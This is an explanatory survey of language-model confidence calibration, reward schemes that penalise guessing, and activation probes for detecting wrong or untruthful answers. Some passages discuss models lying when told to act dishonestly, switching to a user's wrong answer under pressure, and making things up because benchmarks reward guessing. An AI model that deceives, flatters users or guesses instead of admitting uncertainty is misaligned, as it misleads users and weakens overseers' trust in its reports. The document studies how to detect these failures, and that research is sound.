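One study tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025. When a guess had to be within one year, the models' average confidence was 34.2%, but the real probability of being right was 9.6%. When it had to be within 20 years, their confidence was 80.5% and the real probability was 92.0%. The models were overconfident on the hardest questions and underconfident on the easiest, a pattern psychologists have also found in people and call the hard-easy effect. The real probability rose by 82 percentage points from the hardest questions to the easiest, but the models' confidence rose by only 46. The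 simplest explanation is that confidence is a noisy sign of accuracy, so it responds too little when the difficulty changes.

LifeEval separates calibration from accuracy unusually well, because nearly all the models guessed about equally well. The guesses of Claude Haiku 3, a small model from 2024, had an average probability of 53.0% of being right, compared with 53.8% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 56.8% for the best possible guesses. But Haiku's average confidence was 79.8% and hardly changed with the difficulty, giving it a calibration error of 0.267. Gemini's average confidence was 53.4%, and its calibration error was 0.025. The five models trained to reason at length before answering had an average error of 0.037, compared with 0.150 for the other six. The reasoning models also rounded less, with about 61% of their confidences being multiples of 5%, compared with 91% for the others.

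Across the study's six sets of questions, the models were 88% confident on average and right 79% of the time. This nine-point gap depends as much on the mix of questions as on the models, because most models were underconfident on science trivia and reading comprehension but overconfident on logic puzzles from a law school entrance test.

### ConfidenceBench

*ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, July 2026) reports results for 15 models, including newer ones, on 200 multiple-choice questions that are kept private so that nobody can train on them. A quarter of the questions are about moving objects, such as where a marble ends up when someone puts it in a mug with a hole in the bottom and turns the mug over. The others require doing precise arithmetic, recalling a particular word in a famous book, or knowing facts that hardly anyone could know, such as the colour of a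 certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. Each question has four options, and a model must choose one and state the probability that it is right. Guessing at random and stating 25% every time gives a Brier score of about 0.1875.

| | Accuracy | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.103 | 0.069 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.103 | 0.086 |
| Human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.105 | 0.053 |
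| GPT-5 Nano | 70.5% | 0.133 | 0.083 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.0% | 0.145 | 0.096 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.213 | 0.198 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.344 |

Five of the 15 models scored worse than guessing at random and stating 25% confidence every time, although all of them got more than half of the questions right. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite would have scored better, at about 0.25, if it had stated 55% confidence every time, so its actual confidences would mislead anyone who took them at face value.

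The main conclusion of ffrench-Constant and colleagues is that the most accurate model was not the best calibrated. Their evidence is thin, because they rank calibration by the Brier score, and the top two models are tied at 0.103. The Brier score also measures more than calibration. The human volunteer had the lowest calibration error, and GPT-5 at its standard setting, with 0.067, was marginally ahead of Claude Opus 4.6. The middle rows of the table are better evidence that accuracy does not determine calibration. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were about equally accurate, but Gemini's calibration error was twice as large.

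Some results also depend on how the answers were marked. When a model refused to answer, the researchers chose an option for it at random and recorded a confidence of 25%. GPT-5 Nano refused 18.7% of the time. Most refusals were on the word questions, often because a model would not quote a copyrighted book. On the supposedly unknowable questions, the better models stated about 25% confidence but were right more often than that. They look underconfident, but the options may have given away more than the researchers intended. None of the models was among the strongest of autumn 2026, and the human baseline is one person with one minute per question and internet access.

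### Misleading examples

*Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (Lee 2026), a small study of newer models, found worse calibration. Six models read three short handwritten answers to the question "What is happiness? Are you happy?" and matched them to their writers, who were 17, 28 and 45 years old. The 17-year-old's answer was the most formal. Random guessing would get a third of the matches right. In the basic version of the test, DeepSeek V4 got 23% right with an average confidence of 88%, and Grok 4.5 got 35% right with an average confidence of 73%. Claude Fable 5 was underconfident, with 94% right and an average confidence of 67%. Five of the six models were not right more often when they were more confident, and some were wrong more often.

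Lee chose the texts because they go against the usual link between formal writing and age, so it is hard to say what the results imply about calibration. Suppose 80% of people who write in a certain formal style are adults. A perfectly calibrated model would be 80% confident that a text in that style came from an adult. If it were tested only on texts chosen because teenagers wrote them, it would be wrong every time and would look badly overconfident. Lee describes the work as a case study of how such errors arise and does not claim to estimate how common they are.

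### Agents that predict their own failure

An agent is a model that carries out a task over many steps, such as finding and cleaning an object in a simulated house. Its operators may want to know early whether it will succeed, so they can stop it or step in. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, to state at every step how likely the whole attempt was to succeed. After each attempt, the model received a reward based on the Brier score, which compared all of these estimates with the outcome.

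In ALFWorld, a text game about household tasks, four versions of this training reduced the calibration error from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12. Most of the improvement came from learning that success is rare. The agent succeeded in about 20% of its attempts, but failed attempts lasted longer, so only 5.7% of all steps belonged to successful attempts. Before training, the agent's average confidence was 47.5%. Stating 5.7% at every step would have reduced the calibration error to about zero and given a Brier score of $0.057 \times 0.943 \approx 0.054$. The four trained agents scored between 0.044 and 0.054.

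The evidence of real foresight is better in the first three steps, where AUROC rose from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79. Among the tenth of steps on which the agent was most confident, the share belonging to successful attempts rose from 49% before training to between 56% and 66% after. But Hathidara found that the agent had mainly learned which tasks it would fail. In ALFWorld, training did not measurably improve its ability to tell successful from failed attempts at the same task, although it did in a second game, TextWorld. An operator could use these confidences to decide which tasks to give the agent, but could not count on them to show that a particular attempt is going wrong.

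### Why reinforcement learning can make a model overconfident

Pretraining encourages calibrated predictions of the next token because its penalty, $-\ln p$, is a proper scoring rule. The average penalty is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the texts, as in the Great Wall example.

Reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely, has a different effect. Suppose "A" is the right answer in 60% of similar cases and "B" in 40%. If the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the model answers "A" with probability $q$, its expected reward is

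$$0.6q + 0.4(1-q) = 0.4 + 0.2q$$

This is highest when $q = 1$. Training therefore pushes the model toward answering "A" every time, although "A" is right only 60% of the time. Always answering "A" gets the most answers right, but the model's probability for "A" no longer indicates how likely "A" is to be correct. Lee reports that Xie and colleagues (2026) likewise trace overconfidence to training that maximises a reward, and find that training to imitate examples tends to produce calibrated confidence.

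A reward for right answers doesn't depend on the confidence a model states, such as "I am 90% sure", so it neither causes overconfidence nor corrects it. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, found that even before any further training, three models stated a confidence below 0.5 in fewer than 5% of their answers to a set of mathematics questions. Human feedback may make overconfidence worse. Michael and colleagues suggest that if people prefer answers that sound sure, rewarding those answers will teach models to sound sure.

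### Adding the Brier score to the reward

Rewarding a model for good confidences can improve its calibration, but it can also favor wrong answers. If the reward is only the negative of the Brier score, the model can get the maximum reward of zero by giving an answer that is certainly wrong and stating a confidence of zero. If it instead gives an answer with probability $p$ of being right and states $p$ as its confidence, its expected reward is $-p(1-p)$, which is −0.24 at $p = 0.6$.

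Damani and colleagues, in *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), proposed adding a reward for being right. If $z$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $c$ is the stated confidence, the reward is

$$R = z - (c - z)^2$$

If the model reports its confidence honestly, its expected reward is now $p - p(1-p) = p^2$. This increases with $p$, so the model does best by giving the answer most likely to be right and stating its probability truthfully.

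If the Brier part counts double, the expected reward is $p(2p-1)$, which is negative whenever $p$ is below one half. A model would then do better to give up on any question it would probably get wrong. *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested these predictions by training a small model, Qwen 2.5 (3B), with each reward.

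| Reward | Accuracy, easy mathematics | Accuracy, hard reading questions |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers only | 95.4% | 21.0% |
| Brier score only | 0.03% | 0% |
| Right answers, with the Brier part counting double | 95.3% | 9.6% |
| Right answers and Brier score equally | 95.3% | 20.3% |

With only the Brier score as a reward, the model almost completely stopped giving right answers. When the Brier score had double weight, accuracy fell by more than half on the hard reading questions but did not fall on the easy mathematics, as the formula predicts. With equal weights, the model kept its accuracy on both. Of the models that Tan and colleagues compared in detail, the one trained only for right answers was the most overconfident, and the one trained with equal weights was well calibrated.

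Wang and colleagues measured the same effect in a larger model, Qwen3-8B, which they trained on mathematics and tested on eight mathematical and eight general benchmarks.

| Further training | Accuracy, mathematics | ECE, mathematics | Accuracy, general | ECE, general |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.3% | 0.344 | 45.4% | 0.469 |
| Reward for right answers | 64.2% | 0.315 | 43.9% | 0.515 |
| Reward for right answers and Brier score | 65.3% | 0.145 | 44.0% | 0.312 |
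| The same, after practice with varied confidences | 67.2% | 0.086 | 45.7% | 0.182 |

Training only for right answers slightly improved calibration on mathematics, because accuracy rose, and worsened it on the general questions, where accuracy fell. Reinforcement learning therefore does not always increase overconfidence. This model was already very overconfident, and the training mostly left it that way. Adding the Brier score more than halved the calibration error on mathematics, but the error was still 0.312 on questions unlike those in training.

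The remaining error is partly another hard-easy effect. After training with the Brier score, the model was 39 percentage points less accurate on one mathematics benchmark than on an easier one, but its confidence was only about 10 points lower. Wang and colleagues attribute this to reinforcement learning, which can reward only the confidences a model outputs. If a model rarely outputs 0.3, training rarely reinforces that value, even on questions where it would score well.

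They therefore first trained the model to imitate a wide range of confidences. They had it answer each question 50 times and gave each answer a confidence halfway between the share of right answers and that answer's own score, which was 1 if right and 0 if wrong. If 20 of the 50 answers were right, the right ones got 0.7 and the wrong ones 0.2, which averages to the true success rate of 0.4. This training roughly halved the calibration error on general questions even without reinforcement learning, but AUROC, which measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, fell from 0.66 to 0.61.

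All these rewards take $z$ from an answer key, so errors in the key end up in the model's confidences. Suppose answers of a certain kind are right 90% of the time, but the key marks one in nine of the right answers wrong. The reward is then highest at a confidence of 0.8. A model that learns to report 0.8 will be calibrated against the key but underconfident, since 90% of its answers are right.

### Marking schemes that reward guessing

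Benchmarks create similar incentives even when nobody asks the model how confident it is. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai et al., 2025) points out that most popular benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a model can only gain by guessing. The paper argues that developers who train and select models for high scores produce models that make things up when they don't know the answer.

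They propose telling the model in the question that a wrong answer will cost $t/(1-t)$ points, for some threshold $t$, and that "I don't know" scores zero. Answering then has a positive expected score only if

$$p - (1-p)\frac{t}{1-t} > 0$$

which is true exactly when $p > t$. With a threshold of 0.75, for example, a wrong answer costs three points.

The scoring scheme can change whether a cautious model ranks above a reckless one. The network that got 40 of 50 answers right at confidence 0.9 and 30 of 50 at 0.6 scores 70 points on an ordinary benchmark if it answers everything, and 40 if it says "I don't know" whenever its confidence is 0.6. With a penalty of three points for each wrong answer, answering everything scores $70 - 3 \times 30 = -20$, and saying "I don't know" at 0.6 scores $40 - 3 \times 10 = 10$.

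This proposal is closely related to the combined reward for right answers and good confidences. Tan and colleagues show that one can build such rewards by imagining that the model takes the same test at every threshold and answers whenever its stated confidence is above the threshold. If the test at threshold $t$ counts with weight $2(1-t)$, a right answer at confidence $c$ earns

$$\int_0^c 2(1-t)\,dt = 1 - (1-c)^2$$

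and a wrong answer earns

$$-\int_0^c 2t\,dt = -c^2$$

Damani and colleagues proposed exactly these rewards. Anyone who uses the Brier score therefore assumes a particular mix of situations, from those in which a wrong answer does no harm to those in which it is much worse than giving no answer.

Developers who want a different mix can choose different weights, and many choices still reward honesty. A company that makes a quiz game may set the threshold near zero, because a bad guess does the player no harm. For a model that recommends drug doses, a threshold of 0.99 would make one wrong answer lose as many points as 99 right ones earn. Calibration can help a model decide when to answer with either threshold, but doctors and developers still have to decide how bad a wrong dose is.

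## Can evidence from inside a network show that an output is wrong?

A network's stated confidence is itself an output, so training can distort it. Many researchers have therefore looked for signs of error in the network's activations. If the activations differ between right and wrong answers, a developer could spot a mistake in a new answer without knowing the right one.

### Signs of error in the activations

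There is good evidence that a network's activations differ between correct and incorrect answers. Srey, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Signals to Transfer*, trained probes to predict whether five open-weight language models had correctly answered questions from seven benchmarks on subjects such as trivia, science and common sense. Probes on the activations at the last token of the answer reached an average AUROC of 0.82, where 0.5 is chance, and 128 to 256 marked answers were usually enough to train a useful probe.

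*Efficient Test-Time Scaling of Multi-Step Reasoning by Probing Internal States* applies the same idea to each step of a model's reasoning. Its probes had fewer than 10 million weights, yet they matched or beat purpose-built checking models up to 810 times larger.

In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026), activations from early in a model's reasoning predicted whether its final answer would be right, but much of their predictive power reflected how hard the question was. Once difficulty was accounted for, the activations added little across questions, although they still helped distinguish right from wrong answers to the same question.

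Srey and colleagues also ran claims written by one model through a second model and applied a probe to the second model's activations. This sometimes worked as well as probing the model that wrote the claims. A probe that succeeds this way can't depend on information found only inside the first model. It may detect that the claim is false, or only that claims of this type are often false. The second kind of warning is useful, but it is closer to a forecast than to finding an error in the particular claim.

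### The labels on the training statements

To train a truth probe, researchers collect simple statements, such as "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Japan", and label each one 1 for true or 0 for false. They run the statements through the language model, whose weights stay fixed, and record the activations $h(x)$ at one layer, often at the last token. They then search for weights $w$ and a number $b$ such that

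$$p(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w^\top h(x)+b)}}$$

is close to 1 for the statements labelled true and close to 0 for the others. Finally, they test the probe on statements that they left out of training.

Only the labels connect this procedure with truth. If someone swapped the true and false labels, training would produce the same probe with the signs of $w$ and $b$ reversed, and it would detect falsehood as well as the original detected truth.

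A few wrong labels can also change what the probe detects. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 statements are popular myths, such as the claim that the Great Wall is visible from the Moon, and that popular belief is right about the other 980. If the labels come from an encyclopedia, a direction that tracks truth fits all 1,000 labels and a direction that tracks popular belief fits 980. If the labels come from people who believe the myths, popular belief fits all 1,000 and truth fits 980, even though the model and its activations are the same.

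A probe that predicts whether answers are correct is trained on labels that come from marking those answers. Srey and colleagues tested several marking methods on samples of 100 answers. For science questions, ROUGE-L, a score based on how many words an answer shares with the reference answer, agreed with a human annotator only 55% of the time, while a language model acting as judge agreed 94% of the time. But the same judge marked every claim in a sample about books as true, so a probe could not have learned anything about errors from those labels. Srey and colleagues therefore tell readers to interpret their results as "agreement with the chosen annotation protocol".

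### Consistency without labels

Burns, Ye and colleagues tried to do without labels in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022). They turned each yes/no question into two texts, one answered "yes" and the other "no", and recorded the activations for both. They subtracted the average activations of all the "yes" texts and of all the "no" texts, so that a probe could not simply detect the word. Then they trained a probe to make this penalty small, where $p^+$ and $p^-$ are its outputs for the two texts:

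$$\big(p^+ - (1-p^-)\big)^2 + \min(p^+, p^-)^2$$

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to one, as the probabilities of a statement and its negation should. The second term rules out the trivial solution of giving both texts a probability of 0.5. Across six models and ten sets of questions, the method was on average about four percentage points more accurate than the models' own answers.

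However, consistency does not determine whether a high score means "true" or "false". A probe that gives "Paris is in France" 0.9 and its negation 0.1 has the same penalty, 0.01, as a probe that gives them 0.1 and 0.9. Burns and colleagues therefore scored each probe both ways and kept the better result, which requires knowing the correct answers.

Compound statements can help identify which end of the probe's scale means "true" and which means "false". Joining a true statement to a false one with "and" produces a falsehood, so the end where these compounds fall should be "false". But joining them with "or" produces a truth, and swapping true and false everywhere turns the rule for "and" into the rule for "or". The test therefore works only for someone who already knows that "and" means *and* rather than *or*. This is no obstacle in practice, since everyone who uses the probe knows English,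 but the standard of correctness still comes from the language rather than the activations.

A greater practical difficulty is that negating a statement changes other properties besides its truth. If most people believe a statement, they disbelieve its negation, so a probe for popular belief can be perfectly consistent too. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery* that probes for arbitrary yes/no properties can satisfy the consistency condition. When they inserted the opinion of an invented character, Alice, into the prompts, the method often found Alice's opinion instead of the right answer.

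### The dispute over belief

Burns and colleagues presented their method as a way to find knowledge inside a model even when the model's output contradicts it. Azaria and Mitchell made a similar claim in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (2023), but their method used labels. They trained a small classifier on statements about several topics, such as cities and animals, and tested it on a topic left out of training. Its average accuracy was between 71% and 83%, depending on the language model.

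Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann replied the same year in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*. They accepted that language models might have beliefs, but denied that these methods had found them. In their tests, probes trained on ordinary statements failed on negated ones. A probe that had only learned to associate "Paris" with "France" would fail this way, because it would also classify "Paris is not in France" as true. Levinstein and Herrmann also objected that the unsupervised method relies on a kind of consistency that many properties besides truth have.

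Marks and Tegmark answered with better data and with interventions in *The Geometry of Truth* (2023). They wrote simple, unambiguous statements about cities, number comparisons and Spanish translations, including negated versions. Their preferred probe used the difference between the average activations of the true and the false statements:

$$\theta = \mu_{\text{true}} - \mu_{\text{false}}$$

Adding this direction to a model's activations made the model more likely to label a false statement "TRUE", and subtracting it made the model less likely to label a true statement "TRUE".

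*How High Is 0.6?* (2026) supports part of their case. It compares their published results with those of a predictor that was given only the wording of the statements. When both were trained on number comparisons and tested on Spanish translations, the predictor got 49% right and the probes for Llama-2-13B and Llama-2-70B got 97%, a gap that wording can't explain. But when the training statements all said "larger" and the test statements all said "smaller", the predictor got nothing right, the 13B probe got 7%, and the 70B probe got 55%. The direction in the 13B model apparently tracked something like which number came first, which matches truth in one set of statements and falsehood in the other.

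The interventions are hard to interpret. A direction that makes a model write "TRUE" might encode truth, agreement, or just a readiness to write that word. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, distinguish causal relevance, which an intervention can establish, from causal role, which requires further experiments that separate the rival explanations. They also warn that other parts of a network may compensate for a part that researchers remove. Similarly, silencing a certain brain region in zebra finches disrupts their singing at once, but their singing recovers after permanent damage to the same region.

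In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), Herrmann and Levinstein proposed four requirements that an internal state should meet, to some degree, to count as a belief.

| Requirement | What it asks of the state | Is it normative? |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | It matches the facts on statements where one would expect the model to be right | Yes, it measures the state against truth |
| Coherence | It respects logic and probability, for example by not rating a statement and its negation both at 0.9 | Yes, it measures the state against the laws of logic and probability |
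| Uniformity | The same way of reading the state works across topics | No |
| Use | The model relies on the state to produce its outputs | No |

Accuracy and coherence play the same role here as norms of rationality did in Kim's argument about interpreting people. If a researcher found a state that seemed wrong about nearly everything, she would conclude that she had misread it. But she can't demand accuracy everywhere, because then no model could have a false belief. She has to identify the state using easy statements, such as "Paris is in France", and then trust the same reading on hard ones.

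Uniformity is therefore essential for catching errors. It is a descriptive requirement, but researchers usually test it by measuring accuracy on each topic, which also requires labels. They can test use without labels by changing the state and observing the output.

### Newer tests of transfer

The results for different kinds of question show why a high score on familiar data is weak evidence of uniformity. Srey and colleagues moved probes between benchmarks of the same format, such as two sets of short-answer questions, and between formats, such as from short answers to multiple choice. Three of the 19 kinds of internal evidence that they compared gave these average AUROCs:

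| What the probe uses | Same benchmark | Different benchmark, same format | Different format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations at the last token | 0.819 | 0.792 | 0.603 |
| How attention divides between the question and the answer so far | 0.824 | 0.821 | 0.547 |
| Three numbers for disagreement between layers and uncertainty about the next token | 0.756 | 0.760 | 0.746 |

The first column of figures averages five models and the other two come from Qwen3-8B alone, so only the last two are strictly comparable. From the second column to the third, the probe on last-token activations lost about two thirds of its advantage over chance. The cruder probe in the last row barely changed, perhaps because a probe that uses only three numbers can't learn much that is peculiar to one format. When Srey and colleagues tested probes on claims from longer texts about topics such as landmarks and films, some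 scores fell almost to chance.

Results vary widely in other tests. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) reports a loss of 0.07 to 0.16 in AUROC between two sets of financial questions based on company filings. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026), a probe that predicts the outcome of a model's check on its own answer scored 0.93 when trained on a test of logical inference and applied to trivia, but 0.59 in the other direction. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) reports that probes trained on simple facts judged answers to exam questions better than probes trained on those questions.

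Some probes fail because their sign is reversed, not because information is missing. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) tested probes on negated statements layer by layer. In layers 4 to 10, probes trained on ordinary statements had an AUROC near zero on negated ones. They ranked almost every falsehood above almost every truth, so reversing the ranking would separate the two almost perfectly. In the middle layers, the same kind of probe handled negation well. Levinstein and Herrmann's objection therefore still holds for some layers but not all.

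*The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) concluded from probes' failure to transfer between tasks that models encode truth in several irreconcilable ways. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues reply that this doesn't follow. A probe trained on one topic may combine a direction shared by all topics with one specific to that topic, and it may then fail on other topics even though the shared direction exists.

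Ying and colleagues tested probes on Llama-3.3-70B with five kinds of statement: definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics. Probes trained on any one kind worked well on the other four, but nearly all of them failed on two sorts of lying, with AUROCs around 0.55. A single probe trained on all the data did well on everything. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) found a similar improvement for Mistral-7B, where training on several datasets raised the average score on unfamiliar questions from 0.39 to 0.81, though older GPT-2 models barely improved. Joint training helps only with the kinds of error included in the training data, and Ying and colleagues warn that even a broadly trained probe may miss new kinds of deception.

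In one of their two tests of lying, Ying and colleagues told the model to pretend to be a dishonest person. They counted *true* statements as lies, because the user then expected falsehoods. A probe trained on these labels scored 0.28 on the five ordinary kinds of statement. With the labels reversed, so that true statements counted as truthful, the same probe would have scored 0.72. Whether it failed badly or did fairly well depends on whether it was supposed to detect departures from what the user expected or from the facts.

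They also compared directions that all the topics shared with directions that worked for only one. In Llama-3.1-8B, pushing activations along the topic-specific directions raised the odds of a right answer over a wrong one by about 5% on average, while pushing along the shared direction lowered them by about 7%. These effects are small, but they suggest that a direction can meet the uniformity requirement without meeting the use requirement. Such a direction could still help detect wrong answers, even if the network doesn't use it to produce right ones.

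### Checking the instruments

A probe may succeed because of what it learned in its own training rather than anything the network computed. John Hewitt and Percy Liang introduced control tasks to test for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). For a truth probe, a researcher could give each city a random label and train the same probe to predict the label from statements that mention the city. Suppose the probe gets 95% of the real labels right. If it also gets 90% of the random labels right, its success mostly shows that it can memorise a label for each city. If it gets only 55% of the random labels right, the activations probably differ between true and false statements.

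Researchers can also test an interpretability method by applying it to a network with random weights, which has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues did this in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025) and found features that looked about as interpretable as those from trained networks. Interpretable features are therefore not enough to show that a network has learned the corresponding concepts. Some of their structure comes from the text that researchers feed into the network.

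Researchers can also build a network whose workings they know in advance. Tracr, a tool that Lindner and colleagues released in 2023, translates a short program into the weights of a transformer. Researchers can then check a description of the network's mechanism against the program, and if an interpretability method finds a different circuit, the method is wrong. But such networks are much tidier than trained ones, so a method may pass this test and still fail on a trained network.

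*Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues, 2025) proposes four axioms that a description of a trained network should satisfy when nobody has the network's program. The axioms treat the network and its description as two sequences of matching steps. After any number of steps, both must have reached the same intermediate result. Each step of the description must give the network's result when it starts from the network's own previous state. The other two axioms require that the final output stay the same when a researcher replaces the first few steps of the network, or any single step, with those of the description. Each axiom may fail on at most a share $\epsilon$ of inputs. Checking the steps one at a time is not enough, because ten steps that each fail on 1% of inputs could together fail on 10%.

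Palumbo and colleagues applied the axioms to a small transformer that decides whether ten conditions on five variables, such as "A or B" and "not B or C", can all hold at once. According to their description, the network reads the conditions and then tries different combinations of true and false for the variables. They had used a conventional program to find the right answers for training, but to check the description they needed only a set of inputs, which they say "need not be labeled".

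A description can therefore satisfy all four axioms whether the network is right or wrong. To satisfy them, a description of the network that memorised false sums has to reproduce its errors.

In *Explaining Neural Networks with Reasons*, Hornischer and Leitgeb (2025) call a network accurate if its behaviour matches reality. They call an interpretation faithful if it matches the network, and correct if its structure matches reality. They tested faithfulness on a network that recognises handwritten digits, by altering the 20 neurons in one layer that counted most strongly against the digit in the image. For every digit except 1, this always changed the answer. To test correctness they had to bring in labelled images, and even then they had a choice of standard because, as they point out, someone may write what looks like a 7 but mean a 1.

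### Probes need calibration too

A probe's output may not be a true probability, even though it looks like one. The last-token probes of Srey and colleagues separated right from wrong answers well on familiar benchmarks, but their average calibration error was 0.216, so a user should not take a 95% score literally as the chance that an answer is right. The probes were probably overconfident because each had thousands of weights and fewer than 1,000 training answers, which let it fit those answers almost perfectly.

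The usual remedy is Platt scaling, which adjusts the scores with a simple curve fitted to additional marked answers. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) compares two probes with four signals taken from a model's outputs. Before scaling, a small neural network used as a probe had the lowest calibration error. After scaling, the output signals generally had lower calibration error than the probes, although a linear probe still had the best Brier score. When there are enough marked answers for scaling, access to the activations may therefore help less than it appears to before scaling.

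An overall calibration score can also hide the cases that matter most. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) counts a wrong solution as missed if the probe gives it at least a 50% chance of being right. Its probe missed a larger share of the failures that came from gaps in the model's abilities than of the near misses. One would expect this if the probe relies on signs of trouble that the model produces, since a model that lacks a concept may give no sign that it has misapplied it.

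### When the activations and the output disagree

Internal evidence adds most when it conflicts with an output. Suppose a model answers "B" to a physics question, but switches to "A" when asked again by a user who says they have a doctorate and believe the answer is "A". Ying and colleagues built their other test of lying from such cases, and a probe trained on some of them could detect others. An answer key can't detect them, because it records only whether "A" is right.

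The conflict does not show which side is wrong. Ying and colleagues treated the model's first answer as its real belief, whether or not it was true, because they wanted to separate honesty from accuracy. If the user is right, the model has given in to her and ended up with the correct answer. There may also be no fault, as when a teacher has asked for a wrong answer to use in a quiz. Calling the output a lie would also require settling whether current models have the mental states that lying requires, which Williams and colleagues list as an open question.

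Internal evidence can also show that a network reached a right answer by a shortcut. Suppose that the network for the ten conditions had learned to answer "yes, they can all hold" whenever all five variables appeared. It would often be right, because conditions spread over more variables are less likely to clash. It might score respectably on a random test, and its correct answers would not reveal the rule. Researchers who found the rule inside the network could call it a shortcut only because they wanted to know whether the conditions were compatible. The same rule would be an exact method for checking whether all five variables were present. Once the researchers had settled on compatibility, they could combine four conditions that contradict one another about two variables with six harmless ones that mention the other three, and the network would wrongly answer "yes".

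## What must be shown besides an explanation before an output is relied on?

An explanation of an output gives the reason the network produced it, and a justification gives someone a reason to accept it. Either can exist without the other. Researchers who find the five-variable shortcut in a network can explain all its answers, but that explanation gives them no good reason to accept any answer. A shopkeeper can reasonably accept the total on her calculator without knowing how its circuits add.

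An explanation can help justify an output if we add a premise about what counts as good evidence for it, such as that a ringed tail indicates a raccoon. In medicine, people can die if such a premise is wrong.

### Asthma and pneumonia

In the mid-1990s, American researchers compared methods for predicting which pneumonia patients would die. They wanted to admit high-risk patients to hospital and treat the rest at home, which is cheaper and, for low-risk patients, safer. Caruana, Lou and colleagues report in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015) that neural networks predicted best. On one set of patients, their AUROC was 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler method that adds up weighted scores. The researchers still decided that the networks were too risky to use on patients.

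They decided this because of a different model, which was less accurate but used rules that people could read. One of its rules was that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying. This was true of the data because such patients usually went straight to intensive care, where the treatment worked so well that they died less often than pneumonia patients in general. But a hospital that sent them home because of their low predicted risk would have taken away the treatment that kept the risk low.

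The model had estimated the first of these two probabilities, and the doctors needed the second:

$$P(\text{death} \mid \text{asthma, usual care}) \qquad\qquad P(\text{death} \mid \text{asthma, sent home})$$

Whether the prediction was a mistake therefore depends on how it is used. It was correct as a forecast of who would die if hospitals kept treating patients as before, and a hospital could have used such forecasts to find patients who needed more than the usual care. But using it to decide whom to send home would have been dangerous. Predictions for the other patients in the records are open to the same doubt, since doctors had treated them too.

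The researchers saw the asthma pattern in the readable rules, not in a neural network, and inferred that the networks, trained on the same kind of data, must have learned it too. They knew ways to remove it from a network, such as leaving asthma out of the inputs, but they worried that the networks might have learned similar patterns that nobody had noticed. For example, if pregnant women with pneumonia also received aggressive treatment, a network might have learned that pregnancy lowers the risk.

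Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained a more accurate readable model on the records of 14,199 pneumonia patients, of whom about 11% had died. It calculates the probability of death $p$ by adding up a separate score for each feature $x_j$ and for a few pairs of features:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \sum_j f_j(x_j) + \sum_{i \neq j} f_{ij}(x_i, x_j)$$

Doctors can view each score as a graph. The model's AUROC was 0.857, slightly better than the 0.843 of logistic regression, so in this case making the model readable did not reduce its accuracy. The model predicted lower risk for patients with asthma, and also for those with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. Researchers in the 1990s study had not noticed the last two patterns. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients, like those with asthma, had received earlier or more aggressive care.

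Deciding which surprising patterns are faults requires medical knowledge. A reader without it might have taken the asthma rule for a discovery. In the model, cancer raises risk more for young adults than for old ones, and Caruana and colleagues accept this because childhood and adult cancers differ. The predicted risk also jumps at around age 86, and they wonder whether doctors treat patients over 85 differently. If those patients receive worse care, it would make them look sicker, the reverse of the asthma problem.

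The correction also has to come from medical knowledge. Suppose a patient's other scores add up to −2.2, which corresponds to a risk of 10%, and asthma contributes −0.3, which lowers the risk to 7.6%. An expert who changes −0.3 to +0.3 raises it to 13%. But the edited model will do worse when tested on other such patients from the same hospitals. They also received intensive care, so about 7.6% of them died, and the model's expected Brier score on them rises from 0.070 to 0.073. A test of fit to the records therefore can't reveal the fault, and it favors the unedited model. The expert can be sure that the score for asthma should go up, but the records contain too few asthma patients who were sent home to establish by how much.

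### Performance before explanation

Caruana (2017) concluded that even a model with an AUROC of 0.95 is not safe to use on patients unless a human expert can understand and edit it. Others think hospitals should ask for proof that a model works and treat an explanation as at best a bonus. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before anyone discovered how it relieves pain. Plausible explanations have also done harm in medicine. For decades, surgeons treated breast cancer by removing the whole breast and the muscle beneath it, because a theory of how cancer spreads implied that this would save more lives. Trials eventually showed that smaller operations worked as well.

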